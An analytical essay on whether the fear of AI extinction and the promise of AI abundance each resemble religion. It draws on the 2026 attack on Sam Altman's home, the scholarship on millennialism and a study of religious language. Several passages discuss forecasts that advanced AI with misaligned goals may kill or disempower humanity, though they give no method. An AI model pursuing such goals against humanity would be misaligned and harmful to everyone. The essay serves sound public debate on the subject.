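# The symmetry objection: do AI optimism and the dismissal of AI risk also resemble religion?

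## The religion charge against AI risk and the symmetry reply

Some critics of the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity call that fear a secular religion with its own apocalypse. Their opponents answer that rival beliefs about AI look just as religious, especially the promise of a world without want or disease. Neither argument is new, and critics first made the charge against AI optimists, whose forecasts they read as a story of salvation. Both sides tend to be too sure of what a likeness to religion proves about a forecast. A violent crime in April 2026 brought the debate to a much wider public.

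### The attack of April 2026

Before dawn on April 10, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. Security staff put out the fire and nobody was hurt (The Decoder, *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home*, 2026). Police then arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Authorities say he had travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). In their complaint, federal officials alleged that he carried kerosene, a lighter and a document about humanity's "impending extinction" by AI, which also appeared to list the names of other AI executives (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026). He faces 13 felony charges. His parents and his lawyer say he has a history of mental illness,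 and as of July a judge had set a date for the preliminary hearing but it had not yet taken place (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

The accused man had written about AI and extinction. Religion News Service reported in *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* that he called himself an "AI safetyist" in a January podcast interview and cited the influence of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) would kill everyone. He had also posted on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. A moderator there warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

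On the day of the attack, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote on X that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear "moral and legal responsibility" for their followers' violence. He added a photograph of Charles Manson, whose followers committed a series of murders in California in 1969. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, called the attack "the logical outcome" of the title of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky condemned the violence. His essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that only governments can legitimately stop the technology. He put some of the blame on the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. Andreessen is usually considered one of them.

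Andreessen's post contains two separate claims. One is that people who spread a doctrine are responsible for what its adherents do. Robert Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, rejects this for everyone involved, including Yudkowsky and the technology executives. He accepts that some kinds of speech make some kinds of crime more likely, and he thinks it is healthy to argue about which. But he sees no reason to treat Yudkowsky's arguments as a bigger cause than the spectacle of very rich people blocking regulation. Responsibility for adherents' actions also has no bearing on whether the doctrine is true. For example, extremists have firebombed laboratories in the name of animals, but this does not show whether animals suffer there.

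The other claim is that people who warn about AI risk are an "apocalypse cult". Readers who accept that description will feel entitled to ignore the warning itself, so this claim deserves closer examination.

### The critique and the reply

The *resemblance critique* is the argument that a claim about AI deserves less belief because it looks like a religious belief. The critic points to features that the claim shares with religion, such as a coming end of the world and a small group who foresee it, and infers that people hold the claim for the reasons that draw people to religion rather than because of the evidence.

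Andreessen had made the argument at greater length in a 2023 blog post, reported in Silicon Republic's *A16z’s Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults*. He wrote that those who warned of AI disaster had "a full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs", though he granted that the cult had drawn in "some actual industry experts". He also argued, as Fortune (2023) reported, that AI is not alive and so has no goals of its own. This is a claim about machines, and one can reject it without settling whether anybody belongs to a cult.

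Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, made a sharper version of the charge on Fox News in September 2026. He was criticizing effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by reasoning and evidence how to do the most good, and which has long treated AI as a grave danger. Sankar called it "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult", according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). He said its prophecies have "no rooting in a technical reality" and that it has been making them since the early 2000s, "since before AI was a thing".

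If people were certain of the disaster before the technology existed, as Sankar's remark about dates implies, then the technology cannot be what convinced them, and it is fair to ask what did. This argument has some force against people who have said much the same thing for twenty years. It has less against Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work in developing AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. An early date also doesn't show that a forecast is baseless, since forecasts have to be made before all the evidence is in. Sankar's other assertion, that the fears lack any technical basis, would be decisive if true, but he would have to defend it by addressing the technical evidence.

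Critics of this kind do not generally think AI is harmless. Townhall's article accepts that fraud, deepfakes and weak cybersecurity are real problems and argues that existing law can handle much of the harm. The critics reject the inference from these harms to the end of humanity, and the idea that lawmakers should act on that inference now.

A religious version of the charge works differently. A writer for Blaze Media (2026), arguing as a Christian, calls the fear of AI extinction "The Evil God Delusion" and "a theology of divinely malevolent machines". He objects that the fear is bad theology, because no evil god exists and human beings cannot build one. He cannot object to a belief just because it resembles religion, since he thinks that a religion is true. His argument will persuade only readers who share his faith, but he applies it even-handedly, finding the same delusion in people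 who fall in love with their chatbots and expect utopia from them.

The *symmetry objection* is the reply that views opposed to the fear of AI risk also resemble religious beliefs. If resembling religion counts against the fear that AI will cause human extinction, it should also count against the promise that AI will cure every disease, and perhaps against the confidence that nothing can go badly wrong. People who raise the objection ask critics to apply the argument to their own side or explain why it doesn't apply there.

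Andreessen is an easy target for the symmetry reply. In October 2023 he published a manifesto that, according to Fortune (2023), repeats "We believe" 113 times and describes AI as a "philosopher's stone". But a creed-like style is weak evidence, because political manifestos have always had one.

Many of the replies to Andreessen and Krishnan in April resembled the symmetry objection but made a different point. Some correctly pointed out that AI executives predict disaster too. Altman himself wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. This is a reason not to blame only the protesters for alarming language, but it doesn't answer the religion charge. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears AI catastrophe and who condemned the attack without reservation in *Political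 Violence Is Never Acceptable*, came closer to the symmetry objection. He noted that some accelerationists call anyone who delays AI a murderer because AI could cure disease. That accusation makes sense only if the cures are so certain that each month of delay causes deaths, and critics claim to find the same kind of certainty in the pessimists.

### Three views of what AI will do

Because their forecasts differ in more than one way, the participants should not be sorted into believers and unbelievers. Three views matter here.

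The *catastrophe view* is that advanced AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares hold it in its strongest form. Hinton and Evan Hubinger hold milder versions. Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction above ten percent. The view reached an unusually large audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 100 million views. Fortune (2026) observed, however, that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023.

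The *abundance view* is the forecast that advanced AI will end scarcity, disease and perhaps death. Elon Musk, who predicts that "Money won't matter in 2036", is its most prominent advocate. The essayist Sam Kahn, in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, reads that sentence as a vision of the end times presented as economics. Many supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), the best-known form of accelerationism, also hold the abundance view, but accelerationism is a position about what to do rather than a forecast.

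The *ordinary-technology view* is that AI will matter much as earlier technologies did, bringing neither catastrophe nor paradise. Sankar represents a business version when he asks how AI can create jobs and prosperity. Nils Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Kevin Kelly, founding editor of *Wired*, rejects both an AI heaven and an AI hell. The political scientist Henry Farrell defends an academic version in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, treating AI as a social and cultural technology, comparable in kind to other human inventions for handling more information than any one person can.

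### The premise that catastrophe and abundance share

Yudkowsky and Musk disagree about the outcome of advanced AI, but they agree about most of what leads up to it. Both accept that AI will soon exceed humans and remake the world, which can be called the *transformation premise*. The catastrophe view adds that people may well fail to control this AI, and the abundance view adds that things will go well.

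Farrell illustrates this with two scenarios associated with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. In Farrell's reading, they are "roughly identical" in expecting AI to become superhuman and nearly godlike, but differ over how well its goals match humanity's. If developers race ahead, humanity dies out or becomes something like a pet. If governments delay and tame the technology, people acquire gods as servants and set out for nearby galaxies. The philosopher and historian Thomas Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, likewise finds that advocates of safety and of acceleration both expect a historic, possibly imminent, threshold beyond which human life as we know it may dissolve. So one person can take both endings seriously. Altman, for example, has warned of extinction for a decade while building the technology that he says might cause it.

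Because both views share the premise, an argument against it weakens both, as Farrell's scepticism shows. He says worry about AI's goals depends most obviously on three propositions: that intelligence greater than ours is possible, that high intelligence requires strong intentions, and that present AI designs lead to superintelligence. He thinks the first is very likely and the other two very unlikely, so the product of their probabilities is very small. If, for illustration, the two doubtful propositions each had a one in ten chance, the product would be at most one in a hundred. But multiplying assumes that the propositions are independent, and Farrell himself calls them "somewhat inter-related". If the truth of one made another more likely, the joint probability would be higher than the product. Still, his doubt about present AI designs counts against Musk's forecast as much as against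 Yudkowsky's, while his doubt about intentions counts only against the catastrophe, since a machine without aims of its own might still cure diseases.

Evidence in favour of the premise also helps both views. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Farrell quotes, concedes the religion charge entirely. He answers "yes, yes, and yes" to whether AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion, whether the people who warn of it seem like a cult, and whether Yudkowsky comes across as a messianic prophet. But he says this no longer matters, because the evidence is now in the news. He has in mind OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had obtained a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Such results make the transformation premise harder to dismiss than it was a few years ago. They are much weaker evidence about which ending to expect, and Farrell does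 not accept that they establish even the premise. He points to the mathematician Nestor Guillen, who argues that a novel idea from a language model should be a source of communal pride for mathematicians, whose accumulated work made it possible.

Whether the religion charge also applies to the critic who makes it depends on whether he accepts the premise that AI will be transformative. Sankar rejects the whole project of building a "machine god", so he can consistently direct the charge at both the people who hope for one and the people who fear one. Andreessen's position is less clear. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, quoted by Religion News Service, says that Andreessen expects AI to be transformative only in the way that the internet was. That would put him nearer to the ordinary-technology view, even though his manifesto calls AI a philosopher's stone. If Brennan is right, Andreessen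 can attack the transformation premise without attacking his own position, but he cannot do so if he means his manifesto literally.

### What the argument runs together

Defenders of the catastrophe view often argue that their critics' objection fails because the critics sound religious too. At least three separate questions must be answered before that conclusion follows.

One question is whether the optimists resemble believers. Answering it requires a strict standard, because a loose one would fit nearly everybody. Moynihan notes that opponents of climate science and of "woke" politics make the same accusation against their targets. One would have to examine the hope of abundance separately from the accelerationists' faith in progress, since one might fit a religious pattern and the other might not. Dismissal also needs to be examined separately. Here it means rejecting AI risk without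 engaging the arguments for it, so it does not cover Farrell, who gives his reasons and allows that he may be wrong.

Another question is whether optimism's resemblance to religion, if it holds, answers the charge against the pessimists. On the face of it, it does not, because a flaw in the optimists' view doesn't make the pessimists' view more credible. If the resemblance critique is sound and applies equally to fear and hope, both should lose credibility, and the view that AI is an ordinary technology would be unaffected unless it also resembles a religion. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who thinks all the Silicon Valley camps share one faith, draws roughly this conclusion. Critics who want to charge only one camp must find a difference between the camps, perhaps in the quality of their evidence or in what they demand of other people, that they did not choose merely to suit their side.

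Both the religion charge and the symmetry reply raise the question of whether a view's resemblance to religion is evidence about its truth. Moynihan finds much Christian inheritance in how people talk about superintelligence. He thinks this is a reason to be vigilant about how they frame the subject, but insists that it does not show the risks are unreal. How much vigilance is needed may depend on the reader. Readers who can follow the technical arguments have little need to know why other people find them attractive. Most readers cannot follow them, and rely instead on the fact that many clever people are worried, or that many are not. It therefore matters a great deal to them whether those people formed their opinions by weighing evidence or in some other way.

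## What it means to resemble a religion

People who call a view about AI religious may mean that it describes the future much as scripture does, that its ideas came from theology, that it gives its holders what a church would give them, or that its holders behave like a sect. Establishing one of these claims does not establish the others, and they bear differently on whether anyone should believe the view.

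### Four kinds of resemblance

A view has a *resemblance in content* to a religion when the two make similar claims, such as that there will be a paradise, a judgement or an end of the world. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected intelligent machines to supersede humanity. He thought some people might expand to the stars alongside them, but other machines would probably eat those "who dally too long on slow Earth" and reuse their matter and energy. The sociologist James Hughes quotes this forecast in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) and reads it as damnation for the late adopters and paradise for an elect.

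*Resemblance in descent* means that an idea came from theology. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote that humanity would converge on an "Omega Point" of union with God. According to Hughes, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber adopted the name Omega for the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence outruns human prediction. This is a clear case of descent, at least for the word. The futurist John Smart, who expects people and machines to merge into one collective mind, has also remarked on the similarity to Teilhard, but two people can reach similar ideas independently. In an older dispute, the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the whole modern idea of progress descends from Christian hope, and Hans Blumenberg argued that it does not.

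*Resemblance in function* concerns what a belief does for the person who holds it. The historian Richard Landes, in *apocalypse!*, an online discussion for the American television series *Frontline*, said that apocalyptic believers find meaning in the smallest details, feel called to a task and are unusually close to one another. Someone who leaves an ordinary job to save humanity from AI may gain all of this, and so may an engineer who thinks she is about to abolish death. Comfort is easier to detect than these benefits. Kevin Kelly noticed that most predictions of electronic transcendence fall within the predictor's own expected lifetime, and he suspected a bias towards optimism. People also write more about the near future than the far one, so Kelly's pattern is only suggestive.

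*Resemblance in conduct* concerns whether people who hold a view revere prophets, cast out heretics and refuse to let evidence count against it. In the same discussion as Landes, the political scientist Michael Barkun described three ways apocalyptic beliefs survive failure. Believers may word their predictions vaguely, treat contrary evidence as planted by the enemy, or predict a series of events so that one failure does not discredit the rest.

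In AI, the inventor Ray Kurzweil insists that the accelerating trends behind his forecast of a singularity in 2045 have continued unhindered through wars, plagues and depressions. Several historians of technology reply that he leaves out trends that stalled. If they are right, this is a mild case of ignoring contrary evidence. A harder test came in 2023, when the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman machine intelligence within thirty years expired unfulfilled. Forecasters can reasonably move such a date if they do so because of something they have learned.

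These four kinds can occur separately. Hughes notes that most scientists think intelligent life cannot outlast the "heat death" of the universe, when no usable energy remains. They expect an end of the world, but do not hold that view as sectarians would. Beijen, Pieterse and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* that the names Saturday and Thursday come from gods. People who use these names are not worshipping Saturn or Thor. A football club gives its supporters a sense of belonging without any doctrine about the last days, and a management fashion can have its guru and its heretics.

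The same holds for AI. One person may share Moravec's forecast because of trends in computing and drop it when the trends change, while another defends a much less dramatic forecast without ever considering a counterargument. The first resembles a religious believer in content and the second in conduct. Conduct matters most for the resemblance critique because it is the only one of the four that directly concerns how people treat evidence. Function also matters, though less directly, because people have a reason to hold a comforting belief whether or not it is true.

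### A template that fits everything

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote the best-known essay on how easily things can be called religions, *Is Everything A Religion?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He had a stake in the question, as a leading writer in the rationalist movement, where much of the worry about AI developed. He was responding to a claim that environmentalism is a religion, with wasting energy as a sin, global warming as the apocalypse and weekly recycling as a ritual. He listed other movements that had been described this way, including transhumanism (the aim of improving human beings through technology), libertarianism, social justice and the Unix operating system. He then looked for the least religious things he could think of.

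He found that investing had a mysterious deity in the market, gurus such as Warren Buffett, and a blissful afterlife in a comfortable retirement. Medicine had white-robed priests, a scripture in the standard textbook, an annual ritual in the check-up, and heretics in alternative medicine. Finally he tried not stepping in front of buses, which has a commandment, a ritual of looking both ways, crossing guards for priests, crosswalks for holy places, and terrible punishment for sinners.

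According to Alexander, the trick is to call any movement's well-known figures "gurus", its books "scriptures", and its hopes or worries about the world's future an "eschatology", a doctrine of the last things. The final label, "faith", is worse than the others because it assumes what the critic set out to show. A critic who disagrees with a view has already decided that the evidence is against it, so he concludes that other people must hold it on faith.

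All three views of AI pass this test as easily as medicine does. Even the ordinary-technology view has well-known figures and essays, and it treats hype as a sin. A feature that all three share cannot help anyone choose between them. To update on a feature, one multiplies the prior odds that a movement is dogmatic by the ratio of how often the feature occurs in dogmatic movements to how often it occurs in evidence-based ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of dogmatic movements and 90 percent of evidence-based ones have gurus. Discovering a guru should then raise the probability of dogmatism from 50 percent to only about 51 percent. If instead 60 percent of dogmatic movements explained away every failed prediction, and only 10 percent of evidence-based ones did, discovering that habit would raise the probability from 50 percent to about 86 percent. A charge that fits everyone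 therefore carries almost no information. Some people make the stronger claim that such a charge refutes itself, but the conclusion here does not depend on it.

People who cite the essay against the religion charge may be tempted to leave out that Alexander thought his own critique went "just a little too far". When Communists offer animal sacrifices to statues of Mao, he wrote, something deeper is going on than having a famous leader. Environmentalism and social justice also seemed to him more religious than gun control or abortion rights, although all four matter about equally to the American left. A person can build a philosophy of life around the environment, choose friends and art by it, and hear it praised at her wedding as what unites the couple, but nobody does this with gun control.

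But these are marks of a culture as much as of a religion. Alexander observes that Shinto is more a collection of Japanese traditions than a doctrine, and that Americans have hymns, founding documents and national heroes. He changes Yudkowsky's claim that every cause wants to be a cult to "every cause wants to be a community". Communities share values, follow rules, admire heroes and shun people who do not fit. He thinks they can do harm, because they mix friendship with belief, and members may take evidence against the belief as an attack on themselves. But he prefers the terms "movement" or "belief-based community", since "religion" implies blind faith before anybody has looked for it.

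This proposal keeps the useful part of the charge by asking how much people's friendships, work and self-respect depend on their fear of AI, rather than whether they are a religion. The same question applies to the staff of a company whose success depends on the promise of abundance. Alexander concedes that somebody could still call "religion" the perfect name for a culture built on shared belief, so the answer depends largely on the definition. In a reply on the blog Large Group Dynamic, another writer distinguishes definitions that rest on one factor, such as the supernatural, from those that require a few clear factors and those that require, say, seven features out of ten. By the supernatural test, none of the three views is a religion, since even a superintelligent machine would not be supernatural. By the seven-in-ten test, the answer depends on which ten features are chosen.

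### Tighter templates from the study of religion

Scholars of religion have more demanding templates, which they built for other purposes. The most useful here concern millennialism, the expectation of a coming perfect age. The historian Norman Cohn, who studied revolutionary movements in medieval Christianity, defined it as the hope of a salvation that is collective, takes place on this earth, comes soon, transforms life totally, and is brought about by supernatural agents. The historian of religions Catherine Wessinger (2005), in *New Religious Movements*, loosened two of these conditions. She includes salvation in heaven as well as on earth, because groups such as Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves in California in 1997, had no hope for the earth. She also requires only that the agents be superhuman, because many recent movements give visitors from space the role God and the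 angels once had, and expect them to act by natural laws. CDAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism*, an entry in a reference work on such movements, calls her definition influential.

Her second change determines whether AI fits the definition. Under Cohn's definition, a machine cannot bring the millennium because it is not supernatural. Under Wessinger's, a superintelligence qualifies almost automatically because it is superhuman by definition. She made the change with flying saucers in mind, not AI, but it admits any forecast that includes a being more capable than humans. Her definition also does not account for one difference. Her superhuman agents are normally unseen and contact only certain people, whereas anyone can open a chatbot and examine the technology that, on the transformation premise, will lead to the superhuman version.

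Wessinger distinguishes two main patterns. In *catastrophic millennialism*, people expect a violent transition to the perfect age, because they think humanity is so corrupt that the old order must end. In *progressive millennialism*, they expect to build the perfect age themselves, by working in harmony with a divine or superhuman plan. Groups move between these patterns, often according to how comfortable they feel in society. In a variant of the catastrophic pattern, *avertive apocalypticism*, a prophet predicts imminent destruction but says that people can avert it by converting, living morally and practising spiritual techniques. In the late 1980s Elizabeth Clare Prophet, who led the Church Universal and Triumphant, taught that her followers could prevent nuclear war by reciting "decrees".

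Hughes first distinguishes millennial beliefs by the role they give people. Premillennialists believe the world will get much worse before a redeemer makes it perfect, and that people can do little about the timing. Post-millennialists believe human achievements must bring about the perfect age. Amillennialists believe it has already begun in some institution or movement, even though bad things still happen. Hughes finds secular versions of all three among Marxists. Separately, he calls expectations of a good ending utopian and expectations of cataclysm apocalyptic.

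Hughes derives four biases from this: excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, fatalism (the belief that nothing anyone does will matter) and messianism (the belief that one person, group or project has a unique role in saving the world). He adds a caveat relevant to critics of AI risk. Great pessimism may be realistic, as it was during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and sometimes humanity really would be powerless, for instance against a burst of gamma rays from colliding stars. He offers the biases as things to check for in one's own thinking, and says outright that he is not judging the evidence for any particular forecast.

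### Fitting the three views

The abundance view fits the progressive pattern fairly well. The change is collective, it happens on earth, and Musk expects it by 2036. Wessinger describes salvation as the removal of the unpleasant limits of the human condition, and people who hold the abundance view expect an end to most of those limits, including scarcity, disease and perhaps death. The fit is weaker on the question of a plan. Progressive millennialists cooperate with a superhuman guide who already exists, while engineers who expect abundance are trying to build theirs. A law of technological progress could count as the guide, and Kurzweil comes close to saying so, but not everyone who expects AI to cure diseases believes in such a law.

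The catastrophe view mostly does not fit catastrophic millennialism, despite the resemblance. Wessinger describes that pattern as a violent passage to salvation, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction, which would leave nobody to save. Hughes observes that hardly any religious movement has foretold an end without redemption. Even Ragnarök, the Norse doom of gods and men, leaves a few survivors on a new earth. Hughes dates the popularity of the idea of a final end to more secular times, especially the nuclear age. Catastrophic millennialists also think the old order deserves destruction, whereas people who fear AI want to keep the world they have. Kokotajlo's scenarios come closer to the pattern, because in one of them humanity passes through danger and then sets out for the galaxies with godlike servants.

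Avertive apocalypticism suits the catastrophe view better, since people like Yudkowsky predict destruction and say how to prevent it. But they propose treaties and laws, which, if they work, would work even on people who had never heard of Yudkowsky, whereas Elizabeth Clare Prophet's decrees depended on faith. To make the pattern fit, the critic has to remove its spiritual techniques, which leaves only a warning that something terrible will happen unless people act. An engineer who reports cracks in a dam gives the same kind of warning. So even the pattern that best fits the catastrophe view fits only when it is reduced to the loose template.

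The biases Hughes describes appear in both camps. He considers dismissing the power of politics to change the outcome a symptom of unhealthy millennialism. Yudkowsky is unusually free of this symptom, since he argues that only law can prevent extinction. Anyone who calls the arrival of superintelligence inevitable shows it clearly. A company that says it must build dangerous AI before a less careful rival does may be showing messianism.

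However, people who fear catastrophe should take one of Hughes's warnings seriously. He wrote in 2008 that whenever millenarians give particular scientists or firms a special place in their account of the end, others should expect violence, and he recommended regulating whole fields of technology instead of singling out individuals. According to federal officials, the man accused of attacking Altman's home carried a document that appeared to list other AI executives by name. One troubled man is not a sect, but Hughes described the danger before there was an AI industry of any size.

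The mapping is forced for the ordinary-technology view, which includes no imminent transformation and no superhuman agent. The closest parallel is amillennialism, if people who hold the view think existing institutions are already gradually delivering the good life. Some may think so, but Farrell's claim that AI resembles earlier tools for handling information does not commit him to any view about whether history is going well. The tight template fits claims of abundance but not the ordinary-technology view. This counts in its favour because it can now be used to distinguish between claims, though not to determine which are true.

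### Can anyone measure it?

So far, the fit between a view and a template has been a matter of judgement. Beijen and colleagues tried to automate a related judgement, whether writing about climate change uses religious language. They collected about 886,000 sentences from the websites of four secular environmental organisations, including Greenpeace and Extinction Rebellion, and five religious ones, including Christian Climate Action. They searched the sentences for religious terms drawn from two handbooks on ecology and theology and arranged by tradition, leaving out words such as "love" and "hope" that produced too many false positives. They also asked two language models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, whether each sentence contained religious language, and told them not to count merely descriptive references. These are the shares of sentences that each method labelled religious.

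| Texts | Word list | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular organisations | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Religious organisations | 11.9% | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| All | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

All three methods separated the religious organisations from the secular ones, as any usable method should. Finer comparisons are less reliable, because which of two secular groups sounded more religious depended on the method. The World Wildlife Fund scored slightly higher than Extinction Rebellion on the word list (2.5 percent against 2.3), partly because of phrases like "ancient fishing ritual". But the two models labelled Extinction Rebellion's sentences religious four to six times as often as the Fund's.

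The word list and GPT-4o mini gave the same label to 98.0 percent of sentences, but nearly all the sentences had nothing to do with religion. Two methods that labeled sentences religious at random, at the rates in the bottom row, would agree on about 96.5 percent. The word list and the models agreed far less on hard cases. The phrase "Mother Earth" appeared in 1,229 sentences, and the word list counted all of them as religious, while GPT-4o mini accepted 34 percent and Llama 37 percent. The models also labeled identical sentences inconsistently. One sentence about hearing Mother Earth's heartbeat occurred twelve times in the data, and GPT-4o mini called it religious twice and Llama seven times. Beijen and colleagues conclude that such models cannot serve alone as objective classifiers, and warn that a different prompt could have produced substantially different results.

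A researcher could run the same procedure on the writings of the AI camps, using the climate figures as a rough scale from the Rainforest Alliance to the Interfaith Center for Sustainable Development. She would need a new word list, and including "doom" or "utopia" could determine the result. She would also have to separate the words people use about themselves from the words they use about opponents, as Beijen and colleagues do for climate, where critics have cast activists as prophets and cultists. Andreessen's post about "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" is full of religious vocabulary, which a careless count would treat as a sign that accelerationism itself resembles a religion. A word count would also miss Musk's "Money won't matter in 2036", which contains no religious words, although Kahn thinks it evokes the end times.

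Even a perfect count of religious language would measure only wording. Wording is some evidence of resemblance in content and, where a phrase has a known source, of descent from that source. It shows little about function and almost nothing about conduct, because people can be dogmatic in dry prose. It also doesn't show whether a view is true. The models found religious language in about a quarter of Christian Climate Action's sentences and in almost none of the Rainforest Alliance's, but that difference has no bearing on whether the climate is warming. To study conduct, a researcher would have to collect dated forecasts from every camp and record what each forecaster did when the date arrived.

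## AI abundance as a story of salvation

Writers were comparing AI optimism with religion well before Andreessen called the pessimists a cult. In 2008, Hughes read Moravec's forecast as a paradise for the elect. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, recalls an even earlier joke. Around 2002, his teacher Sherwin Wine, an atheist rabbi, liked to say that he had always denied there was a God but "never said there wouldn't be one in the future".

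Some optimists have themselves described advanced AI in terms that resemble religious salvation. When Vinge described the singularity in 1993, he wrote that it fitted many of humanity's happiest dreams, among them "a time unending", though he thought the worst case might be just as likely. Kurzweil, who had fewer doubts, predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that human-level AI would arrive around 2029, as Fortune (2026) notes, and that people and computers would merge around 2045. He also wrote that people's mortality would then be in their own hands, which Kahn paraphrases as "we will be gods".

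Sigal Samuel of Vox later extended the comparison to fear as well as hope, describing technologists who believe advanced AI guarantees salvation if it goes well and doom if it goes badly. Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion* quotes Samuel approvingly, but it also quotes Wesley J. Smith's objection that Christianity and transhumanism contradict each other, because transhumanists expect people to achieve immortality themselves while Christians receive salvation by God's mercy. The difference is real, but it does not separate the optimists from every believer, since Wessinger's progressive millennialists also expect to do much of the work themselves, under divine guidance.

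Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil described a technology that nobody could yet build. The people who make the best-known promises today run AI companies or invest in them.

### What the optimists promise

Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. Shin (2023) summarised its promise as "a utopia of shared wealth and super productivity", and his firm's introduction to the interview *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) quotes him as saying that AI can "make everything we care about better". According to NAB Amplify, he expects AI to tutor children, assist professionals, and advance medicine, the arts and work on climate change, and he considers developing it a moral obligation. He argues that technology raises productivity, which brings growth and new jobs, and he ranks AI with or above electricity and the microchip. He gives no dates for these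 changes. The comparison with electricity fits Brennan's remark that Andreessen expects a familiar kind of transformation, despite the essay's title.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave far more detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He first defined "powerful AI" as a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could work alone for days or weeks, and would run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, but he set that question aside and forecast the five to ten years after it arrived.

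He claims that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, so he infers that talent limits the rate more than slow experiments do. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. CRISPR is a natural part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Since most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, researchers could pursue many at once.

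Amodei guesses from this that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts that a hundredfold increase is possible, because experiments take time and some have to wait for others. He worries less about clinical trials, which he thinks are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and he points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. The results he expects include treatment or prevention of nearly all natural infectious disease, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of 150 years. He thinks cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95 percent or more.

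He is less confident about his later predictions. He is hopeful but "not confident" that AI can bring poor countries past where rich ones are now, and he sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace.

Altman (2025) announced in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He expected 2026 to bring systems that can "figure out novel insights", as Fortune (2025) reported, and said that 2027 might bring capable robots. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes his mechanism as a set of feedback loops, in which AI speeds up research, the research yields better AI and robots, and the robots build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI. Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but TechRadar quotes him as saying that "we'll all get better stuff". Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*,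 thanked Altman for publishing the essay but objected that he was reassuring people when, by default, things will not be fine.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is mainly about danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presents it as the sequel to his 2024 essay, written to jar people who underestimate what could go wrong. Amodei says that powerful AI could be one or two years away, though perhaps considerably further, and that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", with "a hugely better world" on the other side. This is nearer to Wessinger's catastrophic pattern than the 2024 essay is, since people pass through danger into a better age. But Amodei doesn't think that the present order deserves to end, and he says that nothing in his account of the risks is meant to convey certainty. He relies on his 2024 arguments for the better world itself.

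Musk made the boldest of these forecasts when he told *The Guardian*, "Money won't matter in 2036." Kahn sees no particular reason to expect this and suspects a sales pitch, since people who think money will soon be worthless may be more willing to hand it over now. He compares Musk to a preacher who announces the millennium and asks for tithes.

### Death, want, the date and the chosen

The resemblance is most striking in the hope of ending death. Kurzweil takes hundreds of pills and supplements a day so that, according to Epstein, he will not die just before the machines arrive. Amodei writes that once people live to 150, medicine might extend their lives faster than they age, so that most people alive today could live as long as they want. He adds that biology may not allow it. His version also leaves out much of the older hope. He thinks copying a mind into software is almost certainly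 possible in principle, but not within the ten years he describes, and he offers no hope for people who have already died. By contrast, Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, told Epstein of the resurrection and the singularity, "In my mind they're the same thing". But Cannon is a religious believer in the ordinary sense, so no argument from resemblance is needed to show that his views are religious.

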